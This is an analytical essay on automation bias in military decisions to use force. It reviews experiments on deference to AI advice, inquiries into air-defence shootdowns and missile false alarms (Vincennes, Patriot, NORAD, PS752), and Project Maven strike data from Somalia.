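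The experiment also tested richer displays, with more detailed advice and explanations in ordinary language. With one version of the interface, people followed correct advice 67.8 percent of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8 percent of the time. With a richer version, they followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 percent). The richer display mainly made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was about 0.3 with the first version and 0.4 with the second, compared with about 2.5 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example.

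Bail judges have shown a similar weakness. When economists compared judges with a risk algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used more relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking recent events. A specialist who overrides a score because they know the local furniture firm moved last month resembles these judges more than one who merely has a bad feeling about the score.

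The argument is much weaker for Skitka's cockpit experiment. The students knew their gauges were always right, so they had no good reason to trust the aid over a gauge. Checking a gauge did take attention from steering, and a student might reasonably have accepted a few errors to steer better, but the aided students didn't steer better.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. The specialist who never opens the afternoon's drone photograph shows the weak form, which the article associates with negligence. If the specialist opens it, sees furniture vans at the dock and approves the warehouse anyway, the bias is strong.

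Whether a person ought to have checked depends on what checking achieves and what it costs. Keep w, c and f from the earlier formulas (the share of recommendations that are wrong, and the shares of wrong and right ones that a check rejects). Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation, G the loss from rejecting a right one, and k the cost of the check itself. Checking is worthwhile when

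wcL > (1 − w)fG + k

For the careful reviewer, with 10 percent of recommendations wrong, the condition becomes 0.08L > 0.045G + k. The check is then worth making only if k is less than 3.5 percent of G when a wrong strike and a missed one are equally bad, or less than about 75 percent of G when a wrong strike is ten times as bad.

To show that someone relies too much on advice, a study therefore has to measure more than how often they agree with it. It has to establish the truth about each case from a source other than the adviser, and count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did. It has to measure how well similar people do without advice, as Skitka did with an unaided group. It also has to record what other information was available and whether anyone looked at it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues for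 this last kind of measurement because people's behaviour during a task can reveal overreliance that the final results conceal. To find out whether the recommendation itself influenced people, a study has to vary the recommendation while holding the information constant, as the Kentucky law very nearly did.

Few studies do all of this, and the laboratory ones use unrealistically high error rates. Experimenters need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so they plant errors in 12 percent of events or 25 percent of trials. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 200 flags may be much less alert than their participants.

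The formula also doesn't show that k and L fall mostly on different people. The reviewer bears k, in time and tedium, while the people in and around the building bear most of L. A reviewer who weighs only the personal consequences can rationally stop checking long before the check stops being worthwhile for the night shift in the warehouse. Experiments in which students lose a few points for a wrong answer can't reproduce that difference, because the students bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

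## Experiments and surveys on decisions to use force

Rovira and colleagues' targeting simulation had only 18 participants, too few to show what sort of person is likely to follow a wrong recommendation. Researchers have since tested thousands of people, including future army officers, on simpler tasks that involve telling enemies from friends or civilians. In one pair of experiments, participants deferred to the machine most of the time. In another study, participants seemed to reject correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

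### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten real rounds, with either ten or seven seconds per picture. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of these features.

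In most rounds the person gave a first answer and then received a recommendation from a "team member". This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it on screen as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right. The person could then keep the first answer or change it. In one of the nine conditions the person received no recommendation and the first answer was final.

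People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. There were only two possible answers and the recommendation was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. People therefore switched to the recommended answer in at most about 46 percent of the rounds where they had first disagreed with it.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used it. When the adviser was an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answer in about 20 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. For example, someone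 who has used a translation app and read some headlines may know that AI can recognise aircraft but not when it fails.

The curve is suggestive, but it shows only how often people changed their minds, and a low rate could mean good judgment or stubbornness. Better evidence comes from people who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right. Among those who knew least about AI, only about half of the changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, no better than chance, compared with nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. The estimates at the top of the knowledge scale rest on few people, though, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned either, so the people who had more of it may also have been more patient with puzzles.

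Telling people that the AI adviser had finished testing, rather than that it was still in training, raised the rate at which they changed their answers by less than two percentage points. People's own skill made a larger difference. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

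### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only AI advice and only the easier rounds, where a person could check the answer against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent.

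Both figures understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, because they include rounds in which it was right. The 702 civilians did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so they must have had about 1,560 easy rounds with an AI recommendation. Kahn and colleagues divide by 1,592, so they counted nearly all of these rounds. The AI was right in about half of them. Without those, the civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of about 796 rounds, or 18 percent, and the cadets in 20 of about 258, or 8 percent.

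The study's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups, uses only rounds in which the advice was wrong. It predicts that cadets will follow such advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. These rates measure the same behaviour as rates over all rounds, but they are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often a reviewer would approve a wrong recommendation.

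Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected correct advice in 718 rounds (45.1 percent) and cadets in 229 (44.4 percent), and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures can't show that either group was averse to the algorithm, because they almost certainly include people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. If the AI was right in only about 796 of the civilians' rounds, 718 rejections would mean that civilians turned down correct advice 90 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, but there would have been about half as many of those as the percentages imply.

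The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it. The cadets knew more about AI, and 14 percent of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 people in the nine-country survey. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while this made little difference to comparable civilians.

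But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered in return for a little course credit. The volunteers may have been more diligent than the cadets who declined, or than members of the public taking an online survey. The civilians also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that most of the public are still beginners. That reply fits poorly with their own theory, in which a little more knowledge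 of AI changes how people take its advice.

The experiment also doesn't measure omission errors. When cadets received no recommendation, they had no chance to revise their answer, so the design can't show whether they would notice an enemy aircraft that the software had missed.

### Random advice about whom to kill

The strongest evidence of deference comes from a simulated drone operation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight grey images of places, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill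 children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong.

The robot's opinion was in fact random, and it contradicted the participant in half of the 12 rounds, whatever the right answer was. Participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of these disagreements in the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, and in 67.3 percent in the second, with 423 people online. They reversed their decision on the missile about as often.

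In the first experiment, participants were right in 72.1 percent of rounds before they heard from the robot. Their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the rounds where the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The loss over all 12 rounds was about half as large, because participants nearly always kept an answer that the robot had confirmed.

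The robot's confirmations did a less visible harm by making people who kept their answer about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the confirmations contained no information.

"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for what the participants did. On average they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them how they were doing. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with the first group in about four of the 12 rounds. This one disagreed in six, a difference that is hard to notice. Given what the participants believed, giving way was often sensible, but they had no basis for believing the robot was good.

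People were somewhat more reluctant to reverse an identification when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. They therefore resisted a machine's mistaken recommendation to strike more than its mistaken recommendation to hold fire. This is somewhat reassuring, but the effect was small and the victims in the game were imaginary.

Holbrook and colleagues' task tests what people do when they are unsure, cannot check, and have an adviser that sounds competent. The researchers point out that it was not a model of military target identification.

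### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less when compared by how often people reversed their first answer after the adviser contradicted it, which is the closest they have to a common measure.

| Participants | Task | First answers reversed after contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults (Horowitz and Kahn) | Aircraft, human or AI adviser | at most 46% |
| 702 young civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | Aircraft, checkable, wrong AI advice | 18–36% |
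| 236 cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Aircraft, checkable, wrong AI advice | 8–17% |
| 135 people at a university (Holbrook and colleagues) | Remembered symbols, random advice | 58% |
| 423 people online (Holbrook and colleagues) | Remembered symbols, random advice | 67% |

The ranges for the civilians and cadets are estimates. They are based on the assumption that 50% to 100% of first answers were right, since wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right.

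Even on this scale, people gave way much more often to Holbrook's robot, probably because they couldn't check what it told them. In the easy aircraft rounds, the wing and tail were still on the screen, so a person who doubted the AI could look again. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, and participants had only their memory of seeing it for two-thirds of a second. The details of each experiment fit this explanation. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder aircraft rounds. In the drone task, participants who reversed an answer had been about 49 percent confident in it, compared with about 66 percent for those who kept theirs.

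The robot's speech seems to explain little of its influence, because Holbrook and colleagues also tested a plain machine that showed its assessment in a text box, and people still reversed themselves 65.1 percent of the time.

The warehouse specialist's task resembles the easy aircraft rounds when the specialist has an hour and a new photograph, but it is closer to the drone task when the specialist has 20 seconds and a label that reads "ammunition store, 0.87". The general's situation is even closer to that of Holbrook's participants, because a brief contains other people's conclusions and usually nothing that would let the general test them. If checking is what protects people from wrong advice, the general, who has the authority, has the least protection.

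All of these experiments also asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A targeting cell usually works in the opposite order. The software flags the warehouse, and the analyst first looks at it already knowing how the software has classified it. The analyst has no first answer to defend and may never consider how the image would have looked without the label, so the rates in the table could be too low for real targeting work. The advice was also wrong about half the time, an unrealistically high error rate that the earlier laboratory studies shared.

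### What officers say about trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint experiment on trust in AI with serving officers studying there and at the Naval War College (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). In a conjoint experiment, each participant rates several invented descriptions, and the researcher varies their features at random to measure how much each one affects the ratings. Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust in each version from one to five.

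They trusted the technology more when it was precise, when it collected intelligence rather than carrying out strikes, when it was not fully autonomous, and when international rules governed it. The differences were modest. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the most precise version scored 0.70 and the least precise 0.59, a gap of less than half a step on the original five-point scale.

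Lushenko presents the results as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines, but a rating can't establish that. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and the officers in the survey didn't decide to use anything. They judged a technology in general, and the survey told them its precision and casualties. The warehouse specialist must judge one recommendation about one building without knowing how it will turn out, perhaps with 40 more in the queue.

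Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may support systems they don't trust. In a later podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko attributes this to senior officers absorbing a message from the top of the armed forces that AI will change war and that the United States must have it to stay ahead. An officer who has learned to support a system despite private doubts might also sign its recommendations despite those doubts, and a survey about trust would not detect this.

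Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also surveyed cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They studied what shapes cadets' trust in military AI, since researchers often assume that junior personnel will trust it in future wars. In the podcast, Lushenko says the study found that cadets can be trained to trust and support "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers. Henschke points out in the same conversation that learning to feel trust is different from learning when trust in a machine is warranted.

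Studies that measured both attitudes and behaviour have found a loose link between them. In Kahn and colleagues' regression, a person's general opinion of AI did not detectably predict whether they followed its wrong advice. But Horowitz and Kahn, with a much larger sample, found that people with warmer feelings about AI changed their answers more often.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen et al., 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant that helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. Each cadet then faced an invented war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and the cadet chose again. The assistant then recommended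 protecting civilians, though more soldiers would die, and the cadet made a final choice.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 percent) changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 percent). But the cadets with a robot were much more likely to say they doubted its judgment. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but none of those with a human adviser questioned whether he could reason about morality at all.

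The second recommendation moved 28 of the 30 who had changed. By the end, 19 cadets protected civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less. Tossell and colleagues think that advice shifted the weight cadets gave to different values without making them obedient, and few cadets said they had simply followed the assistant. But every cadet got the recommendations in the same order, and no group chose three times without advice, so some may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Because the dilemma has no correct answer, the study also can't show that cadets relied on the assistant too much, even if it influenced them.

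### Recommendation and authority in the same hands

None of these experiments gave one person the recommendation and another the authority to act on it, although armed forces normally divide the work that way. In the aircraft task, one participant studied the picture, received the advice and gave the final answer, and nobody had to decide whether to fire. Holbrook's participants decided whether to fire, but each was also the analyst. Tossell's cadets spent three months in a simulated headquarters and then answered the dilemma individually. The officers in Lushenko's survey were the only participants senior enough to command, and they never received a recommendation.

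Nobody in these experiments had a colleague to rely on, so they measure how a reviewer might respond to a machine, but not how a commander responds to a reviewer who has already agreed with it. Dividing the work could help, because the general might ask the specialist what the photograph showed, and a specialist who expected the question might look harder. It could also hurt if each leaves the checking to the other, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

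The second possibility is more worrying given Holbrook's finding that random agreement from a single robot made people about 16 points more confident. A general at the end of the chain sees several agreements, but they may be worth no more than one if everyone relied on the same satellite image.

Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, mainly to study what happens when an organization's procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. The same method could test the division of authority. Researchers could show one participant the picture and the software's recommendation, and give a second participant only the first one's verdict. Only the second could order a strike. In some pairs, the second participant would also see the picture, or the first would have to write down what they checked. Comparing the pairs with participants working alone would show whether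 the second person added anything.

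## Investigations of air-defence and missile-warning errors

Crews on warships and in missile batteries already divide the work much as those experiments would. Operators watch the displays, officers relay their reports, and a commander decides whether to fire. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can compare the machine's recordings with what people remember. Such inquiries usually establish what the machine put forward, who confirmed it, who held the authority, what independent evidence existed, and how much time the crew had.

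### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About 290 people died. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

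The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly, recording a steady climb from take-off to 13,500 feet and the right transponder code throughout. A transponder answers radio queries automatically, and armed forces use its codes in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Aegis did not propose a target because it could not determine an aircraft's type.

The mistaken identification began at a separate IFF readout. A sailor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian military, but the readout kept picking up signals from around the airport as the aircraft flew away. It once briefly showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner on the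 ship's large screens.

Shortly before the launch, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The petty officer's console would have shown it climbing, as would the console of the captain's air-defence adviser, who passed the report on without checking the display. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser testified. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

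Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire, because the rules of engagement made him responsible for defending his ship. He also told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he meant to shoot down an F-14 if it came within 20 nautical miles, and asked whether Less agreed. Less agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. But Less had no usable live data from the ship and relied on the crew's description, so his agreement added no evidence.

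The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the aircraft. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane, while people in the Sides's control room shouted that it was an airliner. On the Vincennes, someone told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. The sailor who reported the F-14 had checked an airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

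Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark and waited until it was about ten miles away.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that didn't answer and kept approaching. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system.

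Crist and Crowe also disagreed about the adviser. Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure the information was accurate, in effect punishing a reviewer for passing on a claim unchecked. Crowe objected that a crew can't double-check every piece of data in a battle, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Crowe did support a change that would have made checking easier. The large screens Rogers used couldn't show altitude, so Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

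### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft, and the battery's crew accepted the identification. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of an air force board of inquiry.

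Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It based such classifications on a track's flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado had just begun its descent, so its flight path fitted the criteria. Its IFF equipment also had a fault that the crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The board thought the criteria were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have had.

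The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. This was weak confirmation, because the computer's classification was already based partly on the lack of a reply. An unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

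The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence without permission from outside the battery, and the board found that they had followed the rules. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed, but a real missile would have continued towards its target.

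In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shootdowns. In the F/A-18 case, the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

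The board found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The board therefore called for more operator control over major actions, with new software, displays and training, but its public summary doesn't propose changing who may authorize a launch. The British recommendations included checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off and coordinating the use of airspace more closely.

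In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg similarly mistook an F/A-18 returning from a raid on Yemen for an incoming missile and shot it down (The Washington Times, 2025). It also narrowly missed a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page Navy investigation that found a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. These findings explain why the crew was badly prepared, but not whether the error started with a machine's label or a person's reading of the screen.

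### False warnings of nuclear attack

In 1979 and 1980, American nuclear command posts received several false warnings of nuclear missile attacks. Missiles from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines could have taken much less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how officers checked the warnings.

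Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground then detected the missile, so each kind of sensor could check the other. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for the warning, assessed the data in a conference with duty officers at three other command posts. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a second conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one as of October 1980.

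On 9 November 1979, test data got into NORAD's live computers by mistake and produced warnings of a mass attack. On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Strategic Air Command staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Meanwhile, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

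The warnings came from a faulty chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. Within minutes the officers concluded that the warning was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were being shown different attacks.

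The officers could check the warning because data from the satellites and one type of radar reached each command post directly, without passing through the faulty equipment. Strategic Air Command had authority only for reversible precautions. It could start its bombers' engines, but sending the bombers to attack would have required further decisions by senior military and civilian leaders. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its take-off was already part of the response to the second conference.

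Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985 auditors from the GAO, which investigates government programmes for Congress, told a House committee that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible, since the auditors were describing steps that come before nuclear war.

The senators advised keeping the people who assess an attack separate from the people who respond to it. They called this conclusion intuitive and admitted that the question had received little formal study. They also worried that staff busy tracing a false signal might miss a real attack that followed. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes changes after the false alarms, including a separate test centre and a rule that no warning could go out until NORAD's commander released it.

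The best-known Soviet false alarm, on 26 September 1983, had fewer checks. A new satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket motors. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but if he had reported a real attack, his report would have gone to people closer to having that authority. Most of what is publicly known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he said that a real first strike would hardly have involved so few missiles and that ground radar had shown nothing.

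### An order that nothing enforced

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran was expecting an American attack. The crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees, and Canadian investigators put it at 105. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, southeast of the launcher, but it appeared to be approaching from the southwest, and the operator classified it as a threat.

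Janes (2020) reports that the unit was under a standing order to hold fire unless a coordination centre authorized an attack. The unit tried to contact the centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the message didn't get through. The centre's staff could have recognized the mistake, because the centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier. The operator waited for a reply, received none and fired, then fired a second missile after watching the first.

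Air-defence units' orders separated detection from authorization, but the launcher could fire without the centre's permission. When communication failed, the separation depended on one person's willingness to hold fire while an apparent attacker came closer.

Iran's official account concentrates on the operator's errors. Canada's Forensic Team, in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, found this explanation incomplete because the unit's superiors should have noticed such a large misalignment. The team also found no evidence of jamming and suggested that the command system may have been overloaded. If so, the people who could have corrected the operator were unreachable when Iran most needed them, and planners could have foreseen that an expected attack would bring heavy communications traffic.

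### When nobody answers

The five questions have these answers in the four cases with the fullest records:

| | Flight 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | NORAD, June 1980 | Flight 752, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's output | Correct track; one misleading IFF code | Wrong label: missile | False missile counts | Track with wrong bearing |
| Who confirmed it | Several of the crew | Battery crew | Nobody | The operator |
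| Authority to fire | Captain | Battery crew, in self-defence | President | Coordination centre |
| Independent evidence | Another ship's assessment | Headquarters' air picture | Direct sensor data | Centre's flight clearance |
| Time | Under 4 minutes | About 1 minute | Minutes | Under 4 minutes after take-off |

In all four cases somebody looked for confirmation and got no answer, but people interpreted the lack of an answer differently. When the airliner didn't respond to their warnings, the Vincennes crew took this as a sign of attack. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency, because the flight crew was busy climbing and talking to two control centres. The lack of a transponder reply from the Tornado also counted against it. The officers at the American command posts treated the lack of a satellite warning as evidence that no missiles were coming.

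The lack of a signal is strong evidence against an explanation only if that explanation would have produced one. A satellite would almost certainly have detected real rocket motors, so the lack of a detection was a good reason to reject the warning. A friendly aircraft may not reply to an identification signal because a power supply has failed, so the lack of a reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

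The Defense Science Board counted roughly 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one friendly aircraft in ten doesn't answer an IFF query, that one in 100 of those descends like a missile, and that every real missile does both. Then 4,000 friendly sorties produce 4,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 4 tracks that look exactly like the one real missile, and a crew that fired at every such track would be shooting at friendly aircraft four times out of five. If friendly aircraft and missiles were equally common, the same rule would hit a friendly aircraft about once in 1,000 launches. The computer's criteria could therefore be sensible in one war but kill many friendly crews in another, depending on the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles.

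For Flight 752, the people with authority to approve firing did not reply. Their silence gave no information about the target, and the standing order already specified what to do if no reply came.

### What inquiries can't measure

Investigators have evidence that no experiment provides, such as recordings of real operations and testimony from people who believed they were about to die. But the record has important gaps. Investigators could use the Vincennes tapes to reconstruct many of the operators' actions second by second, but not those of Rogers and his air-defence adviser, because analysts could not extract any data from their displays.

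Governments also investigate disasters much more often than successes. If an operator notices a wrong label and holds fire, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry, so the investigated cases can't establish how often people catch a machine's mistakes. The Patriot figures come closest. In one month of war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties (41,000 were flown) but 18 percent of the 11 engagements (nine missiles and two aircraft). Neither rate includes the wrong labels that crews rejected.

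NORAD counted 147 conferences its officers held on possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980. None of the threats turned out to be an attack. The record is reassuring about false warnings, but it can't show whether the officers would have recognized a real attack in time, because none occurred.

Hindsight affects how people read the evidence. Anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will notice the person who jumped up to say so, but Rogers heard that remark among many others during a gun battle. Crowe asked readers to judge the decision by what was in Rogers's mind at the time. This standard is fair to Rogers, but it can excuse an organization that gave him the wrong information. Investigators often belong to that organization. Fogarty, an American admiral, found no negligence by American personnel, and Iranian investigators put most of the blame on one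 operator.

The cases do not support a general rule about whether to trust machines. Patriot crews learned to trust their system, which contributed to the Tornado's loss. More trust in Aegis might have saved Flight 655, but the false F-14 code came from a machine on the same ship.

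## Reports on AI-assisted military operations since 2017

Fogarty had the Vincennes's data tapes and could question its crew. Outsiders have had no comparable access to evidence about operations that used newer AI software. Public knowledge of American strikes in Somalia, Israel's campaign in Gaza, the bombing of an Iranian school and the near-boarding of a Chinese ship comes mostly from a monitoring group's counts and from officials and soldiers who spoke to reporters anonymously, along with a few statements from the armed forces and companies concerned.

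### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by training software to find people and vehicles in drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that puts drone, satellite, radar and text feeds on one screen and helps staff choose targets. The video software reached US special forces at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

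*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before that month with the two years after. The records come from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, which published the analysis jointly with the news site The Intercept in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, and the last row of the table is calculated from them.

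| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the rest. The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. Civilians were harmed in about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and about 32 of the 153 later ones. If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

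Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise, although The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could be read that way. The analysis names other causes, one of them serious enough to make the comparison unreliable. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule that required near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the Pentagon let lower levels of command authorize strikes.

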